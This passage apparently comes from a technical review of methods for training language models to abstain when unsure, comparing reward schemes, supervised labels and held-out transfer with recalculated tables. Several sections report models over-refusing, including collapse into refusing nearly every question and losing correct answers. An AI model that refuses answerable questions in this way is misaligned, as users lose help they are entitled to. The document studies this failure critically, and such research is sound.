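| Jha and colleagues | MedMCQA (medical exams), MATH | Yes | Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | 2.5% to 65% |
| TIAR | 656 questions from CRAG | Yes | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B | 50% |
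| UCPO | DAPO-Math-17k (mathematics), MMLU-Redux2 | Yes | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B | Not fixed |
| Abstain-R1 | SUM, a set of mathematics problems | For about 70% | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after supervised training | Depends on the question |

### What the third reward value adds

Wei and colleagues compare TruthRL with a binary version that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Under the binary reward, a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, so the group of seven wrong answers and one refusal produces no training signal. The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers on CRAG, the dataset used for training. The baselines (R-Tuning and RLKF) and the settings (with and without retrieved documents) are the same as before.

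| Model and setting | Prompting | R-Tuning | RLKF | Binary reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no documents | 30.6 / 48.1 | 14.5 / 21.9 | 22.1 / 28.1 | 35.3 / 64.5 | 24.9 / 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, documents | 49.0 / 38.4 | 48.4 / 35.0 | 47.1 / 21.9 | 53.7 / 45.3 | 50.4 / 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no documents | 40.1 / 44.5 | 25.8 / 39.5 | 32.2 / 32.8 | 42.8 / 57.2 | 38.7 / 16.3 |
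| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, documents | 48.8 / 43.5 | 48.4 / 33.1 | 49.5 / 30.6 | 60.3 / 39.5 | 56.6 / 19.4 |

TruthRL gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than both R-Tuning and RLKF in all four settings, so it ranks above them under any positive penalty for wrong answers. With documents, it also beats prompting on both counts. Without documents, it loses a few correct answers relative to prompting but avoids far more wrong ones. The version with a binary reward gives more correct answers but almost never refuses. For Llama with documents, that version would be the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about a fifth of the reward for a correct one.

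TruthRL's THS, calculated against the prompted model, is 24.0 for Llama without documents and 34.8 with them, compared with 2.6 and 15.2 for RLKF. TruthRL can start without supervised refusal training, probably because the prompted models already refuse some questions. When prompted, Llama refused about 15% of the CRAG questions without documents and 8% with them.

Wei and colleagues also tested adding stored labels to the reward. For each question with no correct answer in 256 samples, the modified reward gave 1 for a refusal and −1 for anything else, even a correct answer that appeared later in training. For Llama with documents, this lowered the difference between correct and wrong answers on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7 points. They attribute the drop to the labels becoming outdated as the model's knowledge changed. The same labels raised the binary version's score from 20.8 to 27.4, because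 the binary reward alone gave no advantage to refusing.

The paper also directly compares fixed and new preference pairs for refusal, which is rare. On the same measure, DPO with fixed pairs scored 6.8, barely above prompting at 5.3. With new pairs after each round, the score rose to 12.9, 16.3 and then 28.0, but fell to 19.0 in the fourth round. New pairs helped considerably, but the results were less stable and never reached TruthRL's 37.2.

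### Starting from a model that never refuses

Jha and colleagues tested a model whose refusals were too rare to reinforce. Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct refused only 0.03% of MATH questions when the prompt allowed it, so about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain a refusal. They tried reinforcement learning alone and after each of two kinds of supervised training. One kind replaced a random 30% of the targets with refusals, and the other assigned refusals to questions the model had got wrong, as in R-Tuning. The results are percentages of test questions.

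| Training on MATH | Refusal reward | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.0 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | −0.25 | 66.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| Random refusals first | −0.5 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 39.0 |
| R-Tuning labels first | −0.5 | 21.3 | 33.7 | 44.4 |

Reinforcement learning alone made the model much better at mathematics but did not teach it to refuse. Jha and colleagues credit the random start with halving the wrong answers while lowering accuracy by only about ten points, but their comparison is with the untrained model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the random start gives eight points fewer wrong answers and 31 points fewer correct ones. The refusal reward also differs, but lowering it from −0.25 to −0.5 should encourage answering, so it doesn't explain the drop in correct answers.

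Jha and colleagues attribute the poor result of starting from R-Tuning to too many refusals in the supervised data, which left the model refusing about 60% of questions before reinforcement learning began. That can't be the whole explanation, because with a refusal reward of −0.95 the model refused only 5.4% of the MATH questions but still answered just 25.2% correctly, well below the untrained model. The supervised stage seems to have also damaged the model's ability to solve the problems.

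On MedMCQA, the prompted models already refused about 7% of questions, so reinforcement learning could work without a supervised stage. The next table shows how the refusal reward affected the percentages of MedMCQA questions the models answered correctly, answered wrongly and refused.

| Refusal reward | Break-even | Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct | Qwen-3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
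| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Refusals disappear when the reward for refusing is −0.5, as the break-even rule predicts. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so at this reward refusing never earns more than guessing does on average.

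Qwen's improvement is also less clear when correct answers are counted. With a refusal reward of 0.3, training reduced its wrong answers by 17.0 percentage points and its correct answers by 17.4, so training helped only if a wrong answer does slightly more harm than a correct one does good. With a reward of 0, wrong answers hardly changed, while correct answers fell by almost ten points. Jha and colleagues describe a test set of around 100 questions, which would give each percentage a standard error of up to five points, although some of their figures imply a larger set.

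### Learning that a question has no answer

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples in which a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, reasoned through a question and then answered it or explained what was missing. They then trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning, using separate rewards for answerable and unanswerable questions.

On an answerable question, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for a refusal. On an unanswerable question, it is 0 for an attempted answer and 0.3 for a refusal, plus 0.7 if a small verifier model judges that the refusal's explanation matches a reference. A response to either kind of question can receive one more point for the right format. The labels "answerable" and "unanswerable" describe the question, not the model, so they stay accurate as the model changes during training.

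If the model is sure that a question is answerable, the break-even formula gives −1, so to maximize its reward the model should answer even when it has almost no chance of being right. The reward therefore teaches the model to find flawed questions but discourages it from admitting that it doesn't know.

When the model can't tell which kind of question it faces, its estimate matters. Let $q$ be the probability that the question is unanswerable, $p$ the chance of a correct answer if it isn't, and $c$ the expected reward for refusing an unanswerable question. Refusing pays when

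$$q\,c > (1-q)(1+p)$$

With $p = 0.5$, the model should refuse when $q$ is above 60% if its explanation is sure to be right, but only when $q$ is above 83% if its explanation is sure to be wrong. A model that can't say what is missing therefore has more reason to attempt an answer.

The in-domain test, Abstain-Test, uses the same tasks as the supervised data, plus test problems from SUM. The first two result columns are percentages of answerable questions, and the others are percentages of unanswerable ones.

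| Version of the model | Correct | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | Refused with a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Untrained, five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Supervised training only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
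| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| No penalty for refusing answerable questions | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |

The untrained model already refused some questions, though it refused answerable ones twice as often as unanswerable ones. Reinforcement learning therefore had refusals to reward from the start. Without supervised training, reinforcement learning still taught the model to refuse almost as many unanswerable questions as the full method did, but the model rarely explained the problem correctly, so the supervised stage was needed mainly for the explanations.

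Putting five examples in the prompt, with no training, achieved much of the improvement on unanswerable questions. Abstain-R1 does better than this prompting on every measure in the table, but the fair comparison for its lost accuracy is with the model trained without unanswerable questions, which got ten percentage points more of the answerable questions right. Removing the penalty for needless refusals raised wrongful refusals from 20.4% to 36.2% (last row).

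### Adjusting the credit for a refusal

Pan and colleagues argue that a fixed refusal reward treats all questions as equally difficult. TIAR estimates difficulty from the share of attempts in the group that are correct, $\hat p$, and adds a correction to the refusal's advantage after GRPO has standardized the rewards:

$$A_{\text{refusal}}' = A_{\text{refusal}} + \lambda(1-2\hat p)$$

With the default strength $\lambda = 1$, the refusal's advantage rises from 2.65 to 3.65 in the group with seven wrong answers. In the group with five correct answers, one wrong answer and two refusals, each refusal's advantage falls from −0.71 to −1.37. The correction has the same sign as the original advantage, so it strengthens the existing incentive to refuse or answer but leaves the break-even point at one half. It has no effect on a group of eight wrong answers.

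If refusals earned $1 - 2\hat p$ before standardization, the average reward would rise on difficult questions and correct answers would get a smaller advantage. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two refusals, the correct answer's advantage would fall from 2.12 to 1.54. Pan and colleagues avoid this by adding the correction after standardization.

The TIAR paper reports no results on CRAG, where the training questions come from, so TIAR has no in-domain result to compare with TruthRL's. The paper tests TIAR on AbstentionBench, a collection of other datasets, with one training run per method.

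Zeng and colleagues' UCPO changes GRPO more thoroughly. It standardizes the rewards of correct and wrong answers without the refusals, then sets the refusal's advantage to a multiple $\gamma$ of the correct answer's. If $P_c$, $P_w$ and $P_r$ are the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals in the group,

$$\gamma = \frac{P_w}{P_r+P_w}(1-P_r) - w\,\frac{P_c}{P_c+P_w}P_r$$

The first term encourages refusals when wrong answers are common and refusals are rare. The second term discourages refusals when the model refuses often but is usually right when it answers. The weight $w$ is 1 by default.

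Their case against a fixed refusal reward is partly mistaken. They show that refusals can get a negative advantage when the model does well, and they treat this as a bias that causes overconfidence. But by their own algebra, with rewards of 0 for wrong answers and 1 for correct ones, this happens exactly when the share of attempts that are correct exceeds the refusal reward, which is when the break-even rule favors answering. Their second point is stronger. On difficult questions, refusals can get more total credit than the rare correct answers, so the model may learn to refuse before it learns to solve the problem.

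UCPO has no fixed break-even point. In a group with six correct answers, one wrong answer and one refusal, $\gamma$ is about 0.33, so training still encourages refusal even though six of the seven attempts are right. Zeng and colleagues say that $\gamma$ is zero when the three shares are equal, but their formula gives one sixth; it would give zero if $w$ were 2. UCPO also discards any group that lacks a correct answer or lacks a wrong one, so the group of seven wrong answers and one refusal adds nothing to training, although it is one of the clearest cases for refusing.

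MMLU-Redux2 is the clearest in-domain test of UCPO because Zeng and colleagues split it into training and test questions. The percentages below are calculated from their reported precision and F1 scores.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, correct / wrong | Qwen3-8B, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 / 34.8 | 87.2 / 12.8 |
| GRPO without a refusal reward | 71.2 / 28.8 | 86.8 / 12.3 |
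| Fixed refusal reward of 0.2 | 72.5 / 27.5 | 87.1 / 11.7 |
| Fixed refusal reward of 0.5 | 65.4 / 17.5 | 84.5 / 10.6 |
| Fixed refusal reward of 0.8 | 63.8 / 19.1 | 86.5 / 11.2 |
| UCPO | 60.1 / 14.0 | 80.0 / 7.3 |

UCPO gives the fewest wrong answers and the fewest correct ones. For either model, it has the best overall score only if the score subtracts at least 1.5 times as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one. A fixed reward of 0.5 did well for Llama on this dataset.

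### Collapse into constant refusal

The evidence for UCPO is stronger on mathematics, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is weaker. With a fixed refusal reward of 0.5 or more, the model ended up refusing nearly every training question. On MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, a fixed reward of 0.5 cut correct answers from 45.8% to about 16%. UCPO kept them at about 45% while reducing wrong answers from 54% to 29%. Removing the changing multiplier $\gamma$ raised UCPO's average refusal rate across the mathematics tests from 39% to 80%, so this multiplier does the most to prevent excessive refusal.

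Granite refused every MedMCQA question when the reward for refusing was 0.3. This is another collapse, but it lowered the model's average reward very little. Refusing everything earns 0.30 per question, and the version trained with a refusal reward of 0, which still answered some questions, would earn only about 0.32 under the same rewards. When the best selective policy is barely better than refusing everything, training only weakly favors it.

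Once a model refuses almost everything, it is also hard to bring back. If it attempts a share $a$ of questions and an attempt earns $V$ on average, the expected reward with refusals at 0 is $aV$. Its gradient with respect to the log-odds of attempting is

$$a(1-a)V$$

This is about 25 times smaller at $a = 0.01$ than at $a = 0.5$. GRPO partly offsets this by giving a single correct answer among seven refusals an advantage of 2.65, but a group of eight refusals gives no training signal.

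The penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't necessarily help. Its gradient with respect to the same log-odds also contains the factor $a(1-a)$, so the pull back towards answering fades as the model comes to refuse almost always. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analyse this process for models whose average reward starts below zero. They find that collapse happens more easily with the real penalty than with the squared distance between weights, which some theoretical work uses instead.

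Poor grading can make a model refuse almost every question, even with a sensible reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced TruthRL's language-model grader with a rule-based one, the model answered 3.6% of questions wrongly, essentially none correctly, and refused the rest. They think the rules missed answers that were partly correct or worded differently. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the grader marks only a share $s$ of correct answers as correct, the model's real success rate must exceed $1/(2s)$ for answering to have a higher expected reward than refusing, which is impossible if the grader misses half of the correct answers.

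### How much the reward value matters

Wei and colleagues varied TruthRL's reward for refusing, using Llama models that were given documents. The share of CRAG questions the models refused rose steadily with the reward. The last three columns of the table show the same models' scores when a refusal is worth different amounts.

| Refusal reward in training | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Score, refusal worth −0.5 | Score, refusal worth 0 | Score, refusal worth 0.5 |
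|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 17.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

TruthRL concludes that a reward of 0 for refusing gives the best balance, but it scores all three models by counting a refusal as 0, which favours the model trained with that reward. If a refusal counts as 0.5, the model trained with 0.5 scores higher. The penalty of −0.5 is harder to justify, because the model trained with it scores below the one trained with 0 even when a refusal counts as −0.5. All three models score above the prompted model under each of these values, so TruthRL's gain on CRAG doesn't depend on one choice of reward.

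In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained TruthRL on factual questions without documents and found that the refusal reward gave much less control over how often the models answered. Changing the reward from −0.5 to 0.5 moved the share of questions answered by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three datasets. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PopQA, the higher reward for refusing increased the share answered from 38.2% to 45.5%.

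Standardization may explain why the refusal reward has a large effect on medical exams but little effect here. If a group contains only refusals and wrong answers, or only refusals and correct answers, the size of the refusal reward cancels out. For example, one refusal among seven wrong answers has an advantage of 2.65 whether its reward is −0.5, 0 or 0.5. The size therefore affects the update only when a group contains all three kinds of response. Guessing among four options often produces such groups, whereas a model asked for an obscure fact will usually get it wrong every time.

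Zhang, Wang and colleagues also compared each retrained model with its starting model, using semantic entropy as a filter to withhold some of the starting model's answers so that both models answered the same share of questions. With a refusal reward of 0, TruthRL's answers were wrong 26.9% of the time on average, compared with 31.3% for its filtered starting model. UCPO's answers were wrong 32.0% of the time, compared with 24.6% for its filtered starting model. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers rather than better choices of what to refuse. The starting model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL refused, almost the same as the 84.6% for those the filter withheld.

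## Transfer to held-out domains: labels, example selection and parameter updates

Users ask about subjects that no refusal training set covers, so refusing sensibly in held-out domains matters most. The supervised studies use "held-out" in quite different senses. The table orders their tests roughly by how far they depart from training.

| Training questions | Held-out test | What changes | Test questions |
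|---|---|---|---|
| Half the subjects in ParaRel | The other half | Subject | 13,974 |
| Half the subjects in MMLU | The other half | Subject | 9,155 |
| MMLU | ARC-Challenge | Dataset | 1,172 |
| TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Dataset and style of question | 3,610 |
| TriviaQA | Non-AmbigQA, the unambiguous part of Natural Questions | Dataset and style of question | 5,325 |
| TriviaQA | Who wrote a given 2023 paper | Topic, and every answer is unknown | 1,000 |
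| TriviaQA | MMLU | Answer format | About 14,000 |

ARC-Challenge is a mild test of transfer for a model trained on MMLU, because both use multiple-choice exam questions and MMLU already includes school science. The shift from TriviaQA to Natural Questions is larger, because quiz questions and search queries differ in wording and topic.

### Unseen subjects from the same dataset

Zhang and colleagues split ParaRel's 31 domains by their order in the list, using the first 15 for training and in-domain testing and holding out the last 16. They divided MMLU the same way. The table gives average precision on the held-out half.

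| Held-out half of | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | OpenLLaMA-3B | 68.42 | 69.41 | 71.98 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA-7B | 78.08 | 74.61 | 76.44 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA-13B | 64.12 | 77.30 | 80.87 |
| MMLU | OpenLLaMA-3B | 26.08 | 24.75 | 25.52 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-7B | 66.38 | 68.69 | 67.70 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-13B | 67.38 | 77.41 | 72.66 |

R-Tuning beats ordinary fine-tuning in four rows and loses in two. Its largest win, 13 points on ParaRel with the 13B model, is due in large part to a poor baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 14 points lower with the 13B model than with the 7B one. The two models' accuracy was almost the same (41.82% and 43.38%), but the larger model's confidence was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This drop, like the similar one on in-domain MMLU, is based on a single figure.

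R-Tuning-U, which labels questions by answer agreement, outperforms R-Tuning by 1.8 to 3.6 points at every model size on unseen ParaRel subjects, compared with less than one point in-domain. On MMLU it does worse than R-Tuning with the two larger models, as it did in-domain with the 13B model, so the advantage seems to depend on the dataset.

Confidence transfers less well than the ranking. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, computed within bands of similar confidence. For R-Tuning-U with the 13B model, it rose from 0.064 on ParaRel subjects used in training to 0.124 on unseen ones. Accuracy fell from 70.47% to 48.40%, but average confidence fell only from 77.15% to 61.25%. A confidence cut-off set on familiar questions could therefore let through more errors than expected on new ones. On MMLU, however, calibration error fell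 from 0.120 to 0.078.

The replacement version either answers or refuses, so its results show over-refusal directly. The next table is calculated from the accuracies and answer rates that Zhang and colleagues report. In each pair, the first figure is for subjects used in training and the second is for unseen subjects. "Lost" is the share of the initial model's correct answers that became refusals.

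| Dataset | Model | Answered (%) | Lost (%) | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | OpenLLaMA-3B | 44.7, 40.8 | 12, 37 | 32.6, 8.1 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA-7B | 44.1, 28.1 | 16, 49 | 34.1, 15.0 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA-13B | 44.0, 30.2 | 17, 40 | 34.3, 19.2 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-7B | 9.6, 13.0 | 85, 82 | 2.6, 4.6 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-13B | 42.5, 48.3 | 43, 37 | 11.7, 18.2 |

On ParaRel, over-refusal more than doubled at every model size. The models kept only a quarter to a little over half of their in-domain THS, though their scores were still well above zero, so they refused better than at random. Some of the in-domain score came from learning to answer, since ordinary fine-tuning raised the 13B model's accuracy by 25 points on the subjects it trained on and by only 7 on the others.

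Performance did not drop on the held-out half of MMLU. That half happened to be easier for the initial models, and a new subject may make little difference to a model that treats every question as a choice among four letters.

Min-loss training uses the model's current losses to choose between an answer and a refusal. On unseen ParaRel subjects, the 13B model trained this way answered 55.75% of the questions with 60.42% accuracy, while the one trained with plain replacement answered 30.16% with 76.13% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that min-loss underperforms, which is true if one compares only accuracy on answered questions. But its THS works out higher, at 22.1 compared with 19.2, and replacement is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.7 times the reward for a correct one.

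### Graded labels on new factual questions

Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-Chat-13B on TriviaQA and tested it on three other sets of questions with free-form answers. One was Non-AmbigQA, and they built the other two. The first of these asks who wrote a paper published in 2023, giving only the title, so the model could not know the answers. For the second, the model wrote simple questions on 22 topics, and the researchers kept 1,000 that it could answer, so it almost certainly knew the answers.

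| Method | Non-AmbigQA, honesty | Non-AmbigQA, over-refusal | Non-AmbigQA, accuracy | 2023 papers, refused | Easy questions, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that permits refusal | 57.39 | 5.03 | 46.91 | 28.9 | 1.5 |
| ABSOLUTE | 60.59 | 9.80 | 47.51 | 34.2 | 8.0 |
| CONFIDENCE-NUM | 67.54 | 12.22 | 47.02 | 87.3 | 5.1 |
| CONFIDENCE-VERB | 68.74 | 13.62 | 49.54 | 79.9 | 3.6 |
| MULTISAMPLE | 70.18 | 24.37 | 44.26 | 86.2 | 9.4 |

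Graded labels transferred better than a simple choice between answering and refusing. ABSOLUTE's lead over the prompt in honesty fell from 8.2 points on TriviaQA to 3.2 on Non-AmbigQA, while CONFIDENCE-VERB's lead fell from 13.5 to 11.4 and MULTISAMPLE's from 15.3 to 12.8.

The methods differed more on the questions about 2023 papers. ABSOLUTE refused 34.2% of them and CONFIDENCE-NUM 87.3%, even though they assign refusals to the same training questions and differ only in the confidence prefix. A greater general tendency to refuse can't explain the gap, because CONFIDENCE-NUM refused fewer of the easy questions than ABSOLUTE did. ABSOLUTE gained almost nothing over the prompt, with refusal rates 5.3 percentage points higher on the unknown questions and 6.5 points higher on the easy ones.

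The size of the gap calls for some caution because all 1,000 questions about papers have the same form. A model that learns to associate "Who wrote the paper" with refusal will refuse nearly all of them, so the result may reflect what the model learned about only one type of question. On Non-AmbigQA, whose questions are more varied, CONFIDENCE-NUM leads ABSOLUTE by 7 points in honesty.

MULTISAMPLE has the best honesty score on Non-AmbigQA, but its over-refusal rose from 15.89% on TriviaQA to 24.37%. For every hundred questions, it refused about five more that the model used to get right than CONFIDENCE-VERB did, and about seven more that the model could not answer. Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. On TriviaQA, choosing MULTISAMPLE over CONFIDENCE-VERB was clearly worse, because the model could answer more of the questions and refusing therefore lost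 more correct answers.

Training on answers the model doesn't know also lowered accuracy outside TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a comparison model to give the correct answer to all of the same 8,000 questions, although the original model probably didn't know about a quarter of those answers. The comparison model got 12.3% of the easy questions wrong, while the models with refusal training kept an accuracy of about 96%. Refusal training didn't make the model noticeably less helpful on other tasks. On 1,320 requests such as summaries and emails, GPT-4 gave the original model an average of 8.62 out of 10, CONFIDENCE-VERB 8.61 and MULTISAMPLE 8.56.

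Refusal transferred much less well to a different answer format. After training on TriviaQA alone, CONFIDENCE-VERB refused only 2.60% of the MMLU questions it couldn't answer and MULTISAMPLE 9.53%, although both had refused more than half of such questions on TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues then added a few hundred MMLU training questions, which fixed this for MULTISAMPLE but caused heavy over-refusal. The model must have had some usable signal of which MMLU questions were hard, but had not learned to act on it when a question came with four options.

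### From MMLU to ARC-Challenge

CRaFT and GRAIT select training examples more carefully than R-Tuning does, and for multiple choice this mostly helps in the held-out test too. The THS values below are recalculated from the correct and wrong rates in the two papers and differ from the printed values by at most a few tenths. R-Tuning is again the correctness-only baseline, and "agreement" and "drift" are CRaFT's filters used alone.

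| Method | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that permits refusal | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| R-Tuning | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| With agreement | 13.6 | 14.2 |
| With drift | 13.9 | 6.7 |
| CRaFT (both filters) | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| GRAIT | 24.1 | 34.2 |

Every trained model beats the prompt. With Llama-2, each CRaFT filter alone scores higher than the two together, but on 1,172 questions each of these scores has a standard error of about three points. The test is too imprecise to rank R-Tuning against any version of CRaFT for this model.

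GRAIT's lead over R-Tuning is large enough to take seriously, and it is most convincing with Llama-2, where Zhu and colleagues report 26.5% wrong answers for GRAIT and 38.1% for R-Tuning. The two methods gave nearly the same share of correct answers, 55.2% for GRAIT and 55.8% for R-Tuning.

With Llama-3, GRAIT's lead depends on the large THS penalty for errors, which is 4.1 points each in this test. GRAIT answered 70.2% of questions correctly and 8.7% wrongly, while R-Tuning answered 79.4% correctly and 16.2% wrongly. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, R-Tuning scores 63.2, GRAIT 61.5 and the untrained model 61.1. GRAIT overtakes R-Tuning once the penalty exceeds about 1.2 points.

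The selection of known questions explains most of GRAIT's result here, as it did in-domain. With Llama-3, choosing them at random lowered THS on ARC-Challenge from 34.2 to 14.2, close to R-Tuning's 12.4. Choosing the known questions with the lowest correctness lowered it to 1.2 (the paper prints −0.2, which doesn't match the rates it reports). Removing the gradient-based weights lowered THS by less than a point.

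### From TriviaQA to Natural Questions

The results are very different for open questions. The next table gives refusal rates and recalculated THS on Natural Questions. The full-parameter rows come from the CRaFT paper by Zhu and colleagues, and the LoRA rows from the GRAIT paper.

| Method | Weights trained | Llama-2 refused (%) | Llama-2 THS | Llama-3 refused (%) | Llama-3 THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
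| Prompt that permits refusal | None | 40.6 | 4.8 | 30.3 | 5.0 |
| R-Tuning | All | 56.2 | 4.8 | 57.2 | −0.1 |
| With agreement | All | 40.0 | 5.1 | 36.1 | −5.8 |
| With drift | All | 63.3 | 5.4 | 60.7 | −0.1 |
| CRaFT | All | 61.8 | 6.5 | 53.5 | 0.4 |
| R-Tuning | LoRA | 16.5 | −2.2 | 0.0 | −25.5 |
| CRaFT | LoRA | 11.3 | 1.5 | 15.4 | −11.9 |
| GRAIT | LoRA | 29.5 | 0.6 | 39.3 | −4.3 |

Three of the Llama-2 values printed in the GRAIT paper differ by more than rounding from those calculated from its rates. The paper gives −0.22 for R-Tuning where the formula gives −2.2, −0.80 for ordinary fine-tuning where it gives −8.0, and 0.0 for GRAIT where it gives 0.6. The first two errors look like misplaced decimal points.

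With Llama-3, no trained model did as well as the original model when it was told that it may refuse. CRaFT scored 0.4 on THS and GRAIT −4.3, against 5.0 for the prompt. If THS is replaced by a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, the prompt still beats CRaFT at any penalty below about 1.1 points, although refusing every question beats both once the penalty passes about 0.8. Only full-parameter CRaFT with Llama-2 is clearly ahead of the prompt in the table, by 1.7 points, which is a small gain for a procedure that samples every training question twenty times.

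Of the two held-out datasets, GRAIT outperformed the other methods on ARC-Challenge but not on Natural Questions. On Natural Questions, the prompt did better than GRAIT with both models, and the LoRA version of CRaFT did slightly better with Llama-2. The GRAIT paper nonetheless describes its method as consistently superior on held-out datasets.

The poor scores may be due as much to a loss of correct answers during fine-tuning as to badly chosen refusals. In the CRaFT experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA, with no refusals in the data, cut Llama-3's correct answers on Natural Questions from 40.3% to 21.0%. Of the answers this fine-tuned model gave, 30% were right, compared with 41% for CRaFT and 40% for the model before fine-tuning. CRaFT may have learned which questions to refuse, but with a benefit that only made up for the damage from fine-tuning on TriviaQA answers. Measured against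 the ordinarily fine-tuned model instead of the original, CRaFT's THS is 7.1. That comparison is rough, because ordinary fine-tuning includes answers the model didn't know and CRaFT's training doesn't. Asking the CRaFT model the same questions under a prompt that requires an answer would show how much accuracy it had lost.

Ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU did no such damage on ARC-Challenge. Llama-3 answered 80.3% of the questions correctly afterwards, compared with 80.6% before. This may be the main reason refusal training looks so much better on multiple-choice questions.

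Yang and colleagues' results on Non-AmbigQA also suggest that training on TriviaQA can transfer to search queries. If training changed only which questions the model refused, their honesty scores would correspond to a THS of about 7 for the prompt, 11 for ABSOLUTE, 19 for CONFIDENCE-VERB and 20 for MULTISAMPLE. Zhu and colleagues' prompt with Llama-2 had a similar score, about 5, but their best trained model reached only 6.5.

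Several differences could explain this. Yang and colleagues used a 13B model and left out ambiguous questions. They also used the model's own correct responses as targets, so training should have changed its answers to questions it knew very little. Refusals made up about a quarter of their data for ABSOLUTE and CONFIDENCE, whereas CRaFT and GRAIT used four refusals for every answer. The last two differences would be easy to test within CRaFT or GRAIT, but neither paper does so.

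### Full-parameter training and LoRA

The two papers ran R-Tuning and CRaFT on the same open-question datasets and models, once with full-parameter training and once with LoRA. On TriviaQA with Llama-3, CRaFT scored 21.5 with full-parameter training and 2.0 in the LoRA rerun, while R-Tuning scored 18.8 and −0.5. On Natural Questions, the LoRA version of R-Tuning refused no questions.

Other results in the same papers suggest that LoRA can teach refusal that transfers. The multiple-choice experiments in both papers used LoRA with the same rank and learning rate, and those models learned to refuse on ARC-Challenge. The GRAIT paper's multiple-choice figures for R-Tuning and CRaFT are the same as in the earlier paper, so they aren't from an independent run. GRAIT also used LoRA on TriviaQA and scored 18.5 with Llama-3.

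The LoRA models seldom refused even in-domain, although four in five of their training targets were refusals. On TriviaQA with Llama-3, the LoRA version of R-Tuning refused only 15.1% of questions, compared with 41.4% after full-parameter training. For CRaFT the figures were 14.5% and 45.6%. This looks more like training that was too weak to change the models' behaviour than like a failure to transfer what they had learned. LoRA restricts the update to small added matrices, but the learning rate and the number of passes over the data also affect how much a model changes. The LoRA runs made three passes at a learning rate of 0.0002. That rate is common for LoRA but would be very high for full-parameter training, so the full-parameter runs almost certainly used a different one.

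The evaluation also differed, since Llama-2 with the refusal prompt and no training refused 40.6% of questions on Natural Questions in one paper and 45.4% in the other. For Llama-3 with ordinary fine-tuning, the two papers report the same figures on Natural Questions but different ones on TriviaQA. The GRAIT paper may therefore have copied the Natural Questions figures from the full-parameter experiment, in which case its table mixes the two kinds of training.

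These methods are sensitive to the training set-up, and the difference between set-ups was larger than the difference between methods. CRaFT's filters added 2.7 points to R-Tuning on TriviaQA with Llama-3, whereas the change of set-up took away almost 20. A fair test would train on one fixed set of examples in both ways, tune the learning rate separately for each, and compare the resulting models at the same refusal rate. GRAIT's advantage over the other two methods is also less certain than it looks, since those methods may have been worse suited to the LoRA settings used.

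### When the model can read retrieved passages

Many deployed systems retrieve documents and put them in the prompt. This also differs from training, because R-Tuning's labels are based on what the model can answer from memory. A retrieved passage may supply an answer the model didn't know, or mislead it about one it did.

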